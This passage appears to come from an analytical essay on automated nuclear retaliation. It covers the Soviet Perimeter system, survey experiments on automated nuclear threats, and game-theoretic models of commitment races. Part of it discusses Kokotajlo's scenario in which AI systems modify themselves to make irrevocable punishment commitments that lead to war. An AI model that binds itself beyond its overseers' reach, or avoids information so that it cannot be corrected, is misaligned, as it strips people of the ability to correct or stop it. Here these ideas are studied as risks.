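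How much difference the officer makes is unclear. Podvig asks whether it matters if an operator turns a key after seeing a red light or the signal goes straight to the circuit. If the officer always obeys, the two systems behave identically. Thompson raised the same doubt because soldiers train to follow checklists. When he asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

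There is some evidence that officers do not always follow the procedure. The Rocket Forces command centre once sent a preliminary command by mistake, according to an account in a book by Yarynich that Podvig retells. Only one missile division followed the procedures and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. But the command came in peacetime, when it made no sense. An officer in the bunker would receive the signal in a crisis, after sensors had registered explosions and Moscow had gone silent, and would have far less reason to doubt it.

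Such doubt need not ruin deterrence, because even a modest chance of retaliation can be enough, provided that the attacker knows about the officer.

### A threat that nobody heard

The Americans mostly did not know about Perimeter. Yarynich and Blair had been writing about it since 1993, but former top officials at the State Department and the White House told Thompson they had never heard of it. When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, that the Soviet Union had built a doomsday device, Woolsey said he hoped "to God the Soviets were more sensible than that". *Mertvaya Ruka. Perfect* (2009) reprints the passage describing this exchange.

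The Soviet military kept many things secret, so secrecy alone does not show what the builders intended. Belyakov's proposal offers further evidence. He wanted the system to be automatic and wanted the Soviet Union to notify its adversary when switching it on. These two features would have made Perimeter the kind of commitment that Kahn's doomsday machine illustrates. At least one senior official understood the argument, but as far as anyone has shown, the leadership adopted neither feature.

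Yarynich explained Perimeter's purpose differently, telling Thompson that it removed a "unique responsibility" from politicians and commanders. Former officers who make this argument imagine a leader who has just received a possibly false warning of attack. Without a reliable way to retaliate later, the leader must launch at once or risk never being able to. A leader with Perimeter can switch it on and wait to see whether any bombs fall.

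By Korobushin's figures, the Soviet leadership had a little under 13 minutes to decide whether to launch before the first American missiles landed. Satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the Soviet military did not consider an attack confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. Sending the order to the launch sites took 13 seconds, and the missiles needed another 60 seconds to get ready.

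Invented numbers can illustrate how Perimeter affects this decision. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 70% chance that the warning is real, and counts both launching on a false alarm and failing to answer a real attack as a loss of 100. Launching at once has a 30% chance of causing that loss, so the average loss is 30. If the leader waits and has only a 20% chance of being able to retaliate after a real attack, the average loss is 70% of 80, or 56, so the leader launches. If Perimeter raises the chance of retaliation to 90%, the average loss from waiting falls to 7, and the leader waits. Perimeter raises how likely the warning must seem before this leader would launch from about 56% to about 91%.

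According to Yarynich, Perimeter was meant to convince an eager or frightened leader that retaliation could wait. It would work even if it were kept secret, because only the leader had to believe in it. A commitment machine, by contrast, is meant to convince the enemy that a reluctant leader, like Kahn's president, will retaliate.

The design fits this explanation reasonably well. Perimeter needed explosions on Soviet territory to set it off, and a warning from satellites and radar alone was not enough. Podvig also holds that the main Soviet plan since the early 1970s had been to absorb an attack before retaliating, and a leader who planned to wait would need a system that still worked after the attack.

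But the men who make this argument have a motive. Yarynich had spent his career in the forces that would have fired the missiles, and he had reason to prefer that he had served a system for restraining hasty leaders rather than one for posthumous revenge. He may also be right, but the evidence includes no Soviet document from the time that gives buying time as the purpose, and no known occasion on which a leader waited because Perimeter was on.

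Korobushin, who had a similar career, gave a different explanation. In his interview, he described the system as an answer to American plans, reported in the press, to strike Soviet leaders and command posts early in a war, and said it would have made those plans futile. He also insisted that the main aim of his control systems had been to launch as soon as they detected American launches, and asked why else the Soviet Union would have spent billions of rubles on them. Podvig's book, unlike his more recent article, also describes launch on warning as the main option in Soviet doctrine. If they are right, the Soviet Union built Perimeter as insurance and kept the option of launching quickly.

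The testimony strongly supports the view that Perimeter was meant to ensure that an order to retaliate could get through after a decapitating strike. If leaders trusted the system, it would also have given them more time to decide, and some of its designers may well have intended this. The evidence that this was a leading aim is mainly what former officers said years later.

### The system since the Cold War

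Russian officials have said little about Perimeter, but in 2011 General Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed that it existed, according to il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la "Mano Morta"*. In November 2020 President Putin told military commanders that much depended on the survival of nuclear command systems, and mentioned the creation of an "absolutely protected" command post. The Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV, in *What Is Putin's "Dead Hand"?* (2026), treats his remarks as the first official hint of a large project in the Urals.

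In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who was then deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, used the system as a threat, reminding President Trump on Telegram how dangerous the "legendary Dead Hand" could be. Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to what he called appropriate areas. The exchange shows that mentioning such a system can provoke a military response, but not whether an activated system deters, because Medvedev gave no sign that anyone had activated it.

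On 26 September 2026, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, working with *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, published *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026). It describes Object 1335, a command bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. Procurement records for 2018 to 2024 include more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026), the records also mention at least 24 underground chambers, and the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart.

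Podvig accepts that Russia completed a significant upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated", because nobody had ever deactivated the system. He cites a chronology of the military unit at the site, which the Dossier Center found on a poster. Construction began in 1982, and from the chronology he has no doubt that the facility has been operating for some time. The bunker is also only one of several reserve command posts, and Perimeter is only one of several ways to transmit a launch order. Podvig has the stronger case on "reactivated", since large purchases of steel and cable are evidence of construction but don't show that the system had been off.

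Retired and serving officers have made stronger claims than the politicians. The Insider reports that Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, wrote in 2022 about work to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental duty at the site. Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike". These claims come from articles by military men, not from government statements, and having such a capability is different from using it.

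In a 2006 post quoted by The Insider, Podvig wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". But in September 2026, responding to Khalin, he wrote that the command system could in principle run automatically and had been able to in the 1980s. The two statements are compatible if the first was about the command rockets and the second about the wider system that can order them to launch. If the hardware can run either automatically or with a person in control, whether a person is involved depends on how the operators have set it up, which outsiders cannot see.

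Inshe TV reports that some analysts, whom it does not name, think Russia let the West see the construction to send a signal. But Danwatch found that Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access to the procurement database, which suggests otherwise. Even if Moscow did want foreigners to notice the bunker, the construction would have shown them only that it was large and well protected.

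The Cold War came closest to a contest between two such systems through pre-delegation. Blair wrote that, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders also had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. For a time, officers on both sides may have been ready to retaliate without their leaders, but no war put them in that position. The Soviet Union automated most of the path to retaliation for its own reassurance but kept people at the last step, and Perimeter never faced another automated retaliation system.

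## Experiments on how people respond to automated nuclear threats

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so its history cannot show how opponents would respond to an automated nuclear threat they knew about. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz studied this with survey experiments. They described a Russian nuclear threat to members of the British public and to Members of Parliament (MPs), varied whether a person or a computer would carry it out, and asked whether Britain should defy the threat. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data.

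### The scenario and the two threats

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

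In the human-controlled version, respondents read that Putin would make the final decision and that British and American intelligence had confirmed he had given the order to his military. In the automated version, they read that Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch a weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. They also read that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin, and that the intelligence agencies had confirmed that the order had been given and the system was on.

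Schwartz and Horowitz then asked respondents to estimate the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line. They also asked how strongly respondents supported or opposed Britain joining an attack that crossed it, and how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake if NATO did not cross it.

Putin's threat differs from the retaliation that Kahn and the builders of Perimeter had in mind, because he would be responding to a conventional attack and protecting a conquest. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that the threat could count as deterrence, since NATO has not yet acted, or as compellence, since NATO would have to abandon its promise to defend Estonia. Either way, human leaders have trouble making this kind of threat believable.

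An earlier version of the article, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), reports that every respondent first read a scenario in which Putin only warned NATO not to attack and mentioned that Russian radar and satellites could detect an attack. They answered the questions, then read an explicit nuclear threat and answered again.

### Two samples of the British public

The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants recruited through the survey platform Prolific. About half read each explicit threat. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants, and the third, in October 2024, had 117 MPs. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the human-controlled one.

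| | Study 1 (public) | Study 2 (public) | Study 3 (MPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to cross the red line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In Study 1, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human-controlled one. Total support for crossing it varied less, from 42% to 47%. Much of the effect may therefore have come from people who were already opposed to an attack or undecided becoming more strongly opposed.

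Making the nuclear threat explicit also had a large effect. After the vague warning, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and 54% supported attacking. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56% thought nuclear use was probable and 45% supported attacking.

Schwartz and Horowitz had expected the automated threat to work against Russia's interests by making the British public more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. They found no significant difference between the automated and human-controlled threats on any of these measures. Their explanation is that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed these opinions close to their limits.

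The accident result is a problem for the theory because a threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying makes the punishment less likely. Suppose, with invented starting figures, that people facing the human-controlled threat see a 50% chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks and a 20% chance if it does not. Staying out then reduces the risk by 30 points. If automation adds 12 points to the first figure and 13 to the second, staying out reduces the risk by only 29 points, so automation has raised the perceived risk without giving NATO any more reason to comply.

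Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might encourage the target to back down. This would make sense if backing down led Russia to turn the system off, but Russia's threat included no such promise. Respondents may also not have compared the two risks in this way. Those in Study 1 became more opposed to attacking, and according to Schwartz and Horowitz, their belief that Russia would carry out the threat accounted for a little over 25% of the increase. Something else must explain the rest, perhaps a general dread of nuclear weapons under computer control.

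Study 2 dropped the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz thought this wording might have exaggerated the contrast between the two threats, because a real automated system could have an override. The sentence about Putin may also have weakened the human-controlled threat by reminding people that he could change his mind. Without these sentences, respondents still found the automated threat more credible and more prone to accidents. They were also less willing to cross the red line, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

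*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later article for a general audience, puts the increase in credibility at over 13 points in a survey of more than 1,000 citizens. That sample size matches Study 2. If the figure comes from that study, the blunter wording of Study 1 did not produce the credibility result.

### Why MPs backed down from a threat they found no more credible

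The MPs read the wording from Study 2. There were so few MPs that each read both explicit threats, in random order, so that Schwartz and Horowitz could compare each MP's two answers. The sample resembled the House of Commons fairly well, with Labour members making up 67% of the sample and 61% of the House.

On average, MPs estimated the probability that Russia would use a nuclear weapon at 38.5% for the human-controlled threat and 39.1% for the automated one. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in fifty.

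The importance of automation depends on how one scores the MPs' answers. When Schwartz and Horowitz counted only whether an MP supported crossing the line, support was 13.3 percentage points lower after the automated threat than after the vague warning. Automation accounted for about nine of those points, a net change of about ten MPs in the sample of 117, and making the threat explicit accounted for about four. On the full seven-point scale, the human-controlled threat moved MPs by 0.39 points from the vague warning, and automation added 0.18. Automation had an effect on both measures, but its effect was larger than that of explicitness only on the first.

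Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why MPs backed down from the automated threat even though they found it no more credible than the non-automated one. The first is that MPs may have made the same best guess about both threats but felt less sure of it for the automated one, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer as they might with Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because the loss from wrongly disbelieving could be infinite. By the same reasoning, MPs might accept the limited harm of backing down to avoid a nuclear war whose harm might be unlimited.

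This comparison is flawed because the human-controlled threat carried the same possible catastrophe at almost the same odds, so Pascal's argument would be a reason to back down from both. Being less sure of a probability also does not increase the expected loss. An MP who is certain that the chance of nuclear use is 39% faces the same expected loss as one who thinks it is equally likely to be 9% or 69%.

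The uncertainty explanation therefore needs another assumption. MPs might dislike unknown odds more than known ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Or they might have been unsure how bad the attack would be. The survey asked about the chance that at least one nuclear weapon would be fired, and an MP could believe that a computer was no more likely than Putin to fire the first but much more likely to keep firing.

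The second, political explanation is that MPs may have felt they could more easily justify to voters a decision to back down if they could point to an unprecedented machine. This might be true of MPs, but it cannot explain the similar result in Study 1, because members of the public do not have to win re-election.

A further experiment could separate these explanations. To test for uncertainty, researchers could ask MPs for the lowest and highest probabilities they considered plausible, and for the number of weapons they expected Russia to fire. If uncertainty explains the effect, the MPs whose ranges widened most for the automated threat should be the ones who backed down. To test whether MPs wanted an excuse, researchers could tell half of them that the automation was classified and that voters would never learn of it. If they did, most of the effect should disappear in that half.

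There may also be no real split to explain. With only 117 MPs, the experiment might have missed a modest increase in credibility, and MPs who saw the two threats one after the other might have repeated their first estimate to seem consistent. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that pressure to seem consistent has little effect in most experiments of this type.

### From a survey to a real crisis

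Respondents were told that the system was on, but a government in a real crisis would not have that assurance, and Schwartz and Horowitz expect that its rival would refuse to share the source code for fear of exposing a weakness. The 12.3 points are therefore closer to the effect of an automated system that everyone knows about than to that of announcing one. If people thought there was only a 50% chance that the system was on, and the effect shrank in proportion, it would be about 6 points. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and note that many respondents did not change their views.

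The automated version also differed from the human-controlled one in ways other than who made the decision. It mentioned artificial intelligence, which may worry people more than a simple rule connected to a radar. Its trigger included the "deployment" of strike aircraft, whereas the threat in both versions referred to NATO using such aircraft against Russian forces. Some respondents might have concluded that the machine could launch before NATO had attacked anyone, which would raise their estimates of accidental use.

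A hypothetical 39% is also hard to interpret. In the two-move game used earlier, a side facing a 39% chance of retaliation should attack only if its gain from an unanswered attack is at least 64% of its loss from an answered one. A respondent who gave that estimate and still wanted to attack would have to value defending Estonia at nearly two-thirds of the loss from a nuclear strike. Some respondents may feel that strongly about an ally, but others may have meant only that nuclear use was quite possible. The difference between the two versions is more informative than either percentage, since people who use numbers loosely probably do so in both groups.

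As of October 2026, no other team appears to have repeated the experiment, although researchers have published related work on conventional autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Earlier experiments on these weapons used almost only American respondents and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have raised approval. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* addresses this problem with a cross-national experiment. The experiments on automated nuclear threats are similarly limited because they used only one target country, one aggressor and one invasion.

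In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including Britain, the United States and China. They asked about six military uses of AI, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. This suggests a government might face public opposition if it automated its nuclear launches, even if the threat worked on its enemies.

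But Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who saw greater risks in AI tended to support its military use more, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest some respondents may regard military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, a rival's automated system might frighten people into wanting one of their own. Schwartz and Horowitz asked participants whether Britain should spend more on its military and keep its nuclear weapons, but not whether it should automate those weapons.

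### Testing two automated sides

In all three studies, people faced an automated threat that they could read, think about and back down from. To study what happens when both sides automate, researchers could extend the survey to four versions, in which neither side, only Russia, only NATO or both had an automated system. This would test whether Russia's automation does less to make people back down when NATO has also automated its response. Because the test compares two differences, matching the precision of Study 1 would take about four times as many respondents, or roughly 3,200.

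Even this survey would miss the most important decision, which is whether NATO's leaders would turn the system on. Once it was on and could not be called off, their willingness to back down would no longer matter. A better design would be a game of Chicken played in pairs for real money. Before playing, each player could keep control of the choice or pay a small fee for a program that never backs down.

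The experimenters would let some players see their opponent's decision before making their own, while other pairs would decide at the same time. If commitment works as the steering-wheel example suggests, players who see that their opponent has bought the program should keep control and yield. When players decide at the same time, both should buy the program more often, and collide. The experimenters would also measure how often players collide when no programs are available.

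Researchers could make the game more like a nuclear crisis by having the program occasionally stand firm by mistake after its owner and the opponent had agreed to yield. They could also let pairs whose programs collide pay to cancel both, to see how many were stuck in an outcome neither player wanted. Losing money in a laboratory is very different from losing a city, but researchers would still see how people act when their choices have consequences.

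The players should include people with military training. Researchers can recruit them, as Lushenko (2026) did in *AI, trust, and the war room*, an experiment on trust in AI for strategic decisions with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. But human players can show only whether people would activate two opposing systems, not how the systems would then act toward each other, which depends on their software. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, notes the same limit in surveys of human perceptions.

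## Why rivals would race to commit first

The game of Chicken gives some reason to expect that two governments would race to commit first if both could automate retaliation, though no experiment has yet tested this. If one side has visibly bound itself to stand firm, the other does best to yield. Each side therefore wants to bind itself while the other is still free to yield, and each knows that the other wants this too.

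### Bullies and cowards

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) described how agents could get caught in such a race. He was writing about advanced AI systems, not nuclear states, and about agents he called consequentialists, which choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent ignores history, so if a threat has left it with two bad options, it picks the less bad one, however malicious the threat was.

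Kokotajlo concluded that consequentialists will threaten anyone who might give in and is unlikely to retaliate, and that they will usually give in to credible threats themselves. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

One objection is that giving in invites more threats. A child who hands over lunch money today will probably have to hand it over tomorrow, so even a child who cares only about consequences may do better to refuse. Kokotajlo accepted that reputation usually outweighs the threat when the stakes are low, but thought it might not when they are high. A government would have to value its reputation very highly to accept a nuclear war for it. Repeated dealings don't always make refusing worthwhile either. If both sides expect A to punish B forever for any departure from A's preferred terms, B does best to accept those terms every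 time. Among states, concern for reputation may speed up the race, because it makes losing more damaging.

A side is first in such a race if its rival learns of its commitment before making its own. Suppose A commits on Monday, B commits on Tuesday, and B hears about A's commitment on Wednesday. A committed earlier, but its commitment could not influence B's choice, and now both have committed. This is less straightforward for software agents, because a capable agent might work out what its rival has committed to by simulating it, or just by thinking hard about how it would reason. Such an agent might want to commit before it has thought much about its rival.

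### Why haste produces bad commitments

Kokotajlo compared the race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing a growing pot of money or taking most of it and ending the game. Both do well if they keep passing for a long time, but each wants to take the pot just before the other does. Similarly, agents would do better collectively if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner.

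Whether a sensible government would delay activating its retaliation system to test it depends on how soon it expects its rival to commit. In an example with invented numbers, a government can activate a hastily written system today, with a 1% chance that a flaw starts a war valued at −100. Or it can test the system for 30 days first and reduce that chance to 0.1%. If being the only committed side is worth 1, activating today has an expected value of 1 − 1, or 0. Waiting has an expected value of 0.9 if the rival does nothing in the meantime, and −1 if the rival commits first. The government should therefore wait only if it puts the chance of the rival committing within 30 days below about 47%. The rival can make the same calculation, so each government has more reason to hurry if it expects the other to.

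A hasty commitment may do no harm until years later. Kokotajlo imagined two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullies, but define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are respectable rules for fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

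Rules for a fair split can give different results. Suppose A and B have 10 units of something to divide, and B can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives each side 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side two-thirds of its maximum, so A gets 6.67 and B gets 3.33. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each treats the other's demand as bullying. In Kokotajlo's story, the two systems meet many years after making their commitments and end up in all-out war, although each made its commitment only to protect itself.

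Kokotajlo labelled the post "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held" and ended it by saying he was not certain the problem was big. In September 2020 he added that he thought the problem was one of the most important things to be thinking about. In later discussion he wrote that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such situations gracefully, but that he was not yet confident people would build such agents.

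### If both sides choose at once

The risk that both sides commit depends on how much each knows about the other. If they choose at the same time, the standard matrix applies (1 for winning, −1 for yielding, −100 each for a collision), with "commit" in place of "stand firm". In the equilibrium where both choose randomly, each side commits with probability 1 in 100, so both commit with probability 1 in 10,000.

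Suppose each side loses *D* in a collision, when both commit. If the rival commits with probability *p*, staying free gives an average payoff of −*p* and committing gives (1 − *p*) − *Dp*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/*D*. If both sides commit with that probability, the chance of a collision is 1/*D*², which falls as the collision gets worse.

| Cost of a collision to each side | Each side commits | Both commit | Average loss from collisions |
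|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

The more destructive a war would be, the less likely it is that both sides commit, because a smaller chance of war is enough to offset the appeal of winning. Joint commitment becomes so much rarer that the average loss from war falls.

This is reassuring only if each side correctly judges how likely the other is to commit. If both put that chance at 0.5% when the payoff from a collision is −100, each would expect an average of 0.495 from committing and −0.005 from not committing. Both would then commit, making a collision certain. Nobody has enough experience of automated retaliation systems to tell a 1% chance of commitment from a 0.5% chance.

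### If news travels slowly

Governments are more likely to act on different days and find out later what the other has done. Suppose that each side commits at a constant rate of *k* per day until it learns that the other has committed, and that this news takes *L* days to arrive. The second side has probability exp(−*kL*) of not committing during those *L* days, so the chance that it also commits before learning of the first commitment is 1 − exp(−*kL*). The table gives this chance for two speeds of commitment.

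| Days until the other side learns | Commitment takes 30 days on average | Commitment takes 10 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 30 | 63% | 95% |

The risk depends only on the product of *k* and *L*, so if both governments start deciding three times as fast, their intelligence services must also work three times as fast to keep the risk the same.

Secrecy makes *L* very long. Perimeter entered service in 1985 but did not become public until 1993, when Blair and Yarynich began writing about it. If the United States had been working on a similar system, would have taken ten years on average to commit, and had learned of Perimeter only through those publications, the chance of an American commitment in those eight years would have been about 55%. Unreliable intelligence also lengthens *L*, because a government that distrusts its spies will not change its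 plans on their first report.

With the standard payoffs, a well-informed government would not join a race at these speeds. If the two sides are equally fast, each is as likely to win as to lose, so those gains and losses cancel out and the average payoff depends only on collisions. With a 9.5% chance of a collision, each side averages −9.5 by racing, compared with −1 for letting the rival win. Racing is better than yielding only if the chance of a collision is below 1%. When commitment takes 30 days on average, each side would have to learn of the rival's commitment within about seven hours to keep the chance that low.

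A government might race anyway because it overrates its intelligence services or thinks the rival has barely started. Its leaders might also see yielding as much worse than −1. If losing were a tenth as bad as war, and winning were as good as losing is bad, a 9.5% chance of a collision would be just low enough to make racing worthwhile.

### Making a commitment harder to undo

A side that commits second can still win if its commitment is more rigid. Suppose A activates its system first but keeps an override, and B responds by activating a system that nobody can stop. A's leaders must now choose between payoffs of −1 and −100, so they will probably use the override. If they had expected this, they would have removed it.

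B is taking a large gamble, however. If A cancels with probability *s*, B's average payoff is *s* − 100(1 − *s*), which is better than yielding only if *s* is above 98%. A can therefore deter B without making its system unstoppable. It would be enough for the override to fail, or for A's leaders to refuse to use it, one time in twenty. But A's leaders would have overwhelming reason to cancel, and B knows it, so if the override works reliably, B may be more than 98% sure that A will cancel.

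A could instead announce that its system will behave the same way whatever B builds. If B believes this before committing, B has nothing to gain by committing. But B may want to adopt the same policy for the same reason, and if each side does so before learning of the other's policy, neither policy will take the other into account.

The most extreme step is to avoid information that might weaken one's resolve. If a driver in Chicken puts on a blindfold, the other driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel, because the blindfolded driver can't see it. Some critics of Kokotajlo's argument have cited this as a reason to doubt that anyone would race. One answer is that the blindfold is itself a commitment, since the driver can then act only on guesses made beforehand. If each driver guesses that the other is still watching the road, both will put on blindfolds and drive straight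 ahead.

The Norwegian directive of 1949, which told officers to treat any order to stop as false, was a milder version of this tactic. A state could similarly build a retaliation system that cannot receive messages from the enemy. The enemy would then find it harder to intimidate the state, but also to warn it that it was about to make a mistake.

### Commitment in economic models of bargaining

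Economists have studied the same problem in disputes over money. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) gave the example of a union whose negotiators could not accept less than $2 even if they wanted to, because they had lost control of the members or would lose their own positions.

In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford built a model in which both sides can try to commit to a demand. After making its demand, each side learns privately how much it would lose by backing down, and if the demands are incompatible, it decides whether to do so. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, summarises the result: the two sides may fail to agree, and if large losses from backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement. When commitments seldom hold, a large demand carries little risk, because the other side will often be able to back down and so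 will the side that made the demand. Both sides therefore make large demands, and occasionally they fail to agree because neither can back down.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, studied irrevocable commitments, which are closer to a machine without an override. They found that when the act of committing leaves a side slightly worse off, the only equilibrium that treats both sides alike leads to disagreement with high probability. In two other equilibria, one side takes everything.

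In a simplified model, two sides split a prize worth 1 equally if neither commits. Either can commit to taking the whole prize, which reduces its payoff by 0.05. If only one commits, it gets the whole prize, and if both do, neither gets any of it. When the rival commits with probability *p*, staying flexible gives an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)/2 and committing gives (1 − *p*) − 0.05. These are equal when *p* is 90%, so each side commits 90% of the time, and both do so 81% of the time. If committing reduces the payoff by only 0.01, each side commits 98% of the time, and both do so 96% of the time.

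In 2008 Ellingsen and Miettinen added the possibility that an attempt to commit fails. If each attempt works with probability *q*, their model has a single outcome, in which conflict occurs with probability *q*². The lopsided equilibria disappear because a side no longer has to give up when its rival tries to commit. Suppose that attempts work half the time and use almost no resources. If your rival tries to commit and you don't, you get half the prize when the attempt fails, so you average 0.25. If you try too, you have a 25% chance of being the only one to succeed and a 25% chance that both attempts fail and you split the prize, so you average 0.375. Both sides therefore try, which leads to conflict a quarter of the time and leaves each with less than the 0.5 it would have had if neither could commit.

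These rates are far higher than the 1 in 10,000 in Chicken because fighting in the bargaining models is no worse for a side than giving up the whole prize, while in Chicken it is much worse. If conflict in the last example were 100 times as bad for each side as losing the prize, both would be certain to try only if attempts worked less than about 0.5% of the time. The bargaining models are therefore a better guide to crises in which surrender is nearly as bad as war, perhaps because the leaders would not survive surrender politically or personally.

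Less rigid commitments do less damage. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that wear off at random. The two sides begin with incompatible demands and agree once one side's commitment has worn off. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the agreement. *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* (Tatur) shows that as both sides' power to commit approaches zero, the result approaches an ordinary compromise. Union leaders can wait for a commitment to wear off during a strike, but two automated systems might launch their missiles before either commitment had weakened.

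In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, a less aggressive demand weakens the opponent's commitment by leaving the opponent more room to back down. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately in this model. Familiarity here is a technical assumption about when two sides can renegotiate, so the United States and Russia would not meet it merely by having been rivals for decades.

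Real people also seem less aggressive than the models predict. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In the experiment, responders could commit to rejecting certain offers before the proposal was made, which gave them the same incentives that proposers usually have. They used this power less than the theory predicted, and they demanded less than proposers do in an ordinary ultimatum game. This suggests that people who can commit first may not demand everything, although the participants risked only money.

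### Would rational agents race at all?

Some decision theorists think the race rests on a mistake, because a rational agent would not reward anyone for committing first. Suppose two players have $10 to divide and one of them demands $6. If the other thinks $5 is fair, it can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns less than $5 on average, so the first player would do better to ask for $5, and committing to $6 early doesn't change that.

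The same method works in Chicken. If A has committed, B can yield most of the time but stand firm with a probability just above 1 in 101. A's average payoff then falls below 0, so A would have done better not to commit. If A commits anyway, B's average payoff is about −2, compared with −1 if it always yields. B accepts this lower payoff in the hope that A will foresee its policy and not commit.

If A did not foresee B's policy, the policy only adds a 1% chance of war. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made a similar objection to functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. He imagined someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. A follower of the theory would refuse to pay, which Schwarz thought was insane. A reputation for refusing may well discourage blackmailers, but it does not help against one who has already made the demand. A could also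 adopt its own policy of punishing B for having a different idea of fairness. The two sides would then be back in the same position as Kokotajlo's AI systems.

A related claim is that well-designed agents would never treat information as harmful. On this view, if learning about a rival's commitment makes an agent worse off, its designers should fix how it responds. An agent can make itself immune to this harm by choosing its whole policy in advance and never revising it in response to what it learns, which decision theorists call updatelessness. But Kokotajlo pointed out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent that does it too early binds itself to whatever it believed at the time. He had once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad that he had been unable to commit to it.

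The most optimistic argument appeared on the forum LessWrong in April 2025. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* discusses artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and argues that there is no real time pressure, because an agent's commitment is in danger only once the agent has seen what the other side committed to. The agent can therefore avoid looking, think for as long as it likes, and commit when it is ready.

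The post also proposes a rule to limit the damage if the two commitments clash. Each side commits to demanding a share of a pie and destroys whatever the other takes beyond the remainder. It then destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's share for each point by which its own share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%, so only 6% of the pie is wasted. By the same arithmetic, two demands of 60% would leave each side with 20%, and two demands of two-thirds would leave nothing.

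Within days, the post's author began to doubt the solution. On 13 April the author gave it a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough for the rival to influence it. On 16 April the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might reasonably make an exception and yield to any rival that made itself immovable without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, because the exception cannot have encouraged a rival that did not know about it. But if agents make such exceptions, those that rashly make themselves immovable win after all, and the race may begin again.

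A commenter suggested that if many immovable opponents are built to gain an unfair advantage, agents will learn to distrust and punish all immovable opponents, and building them will no longer bring an advantage. This might be true in a large population of agents that meet often, but two nuclear states would have very few chances to learn this response.

### Which assumptions fit states

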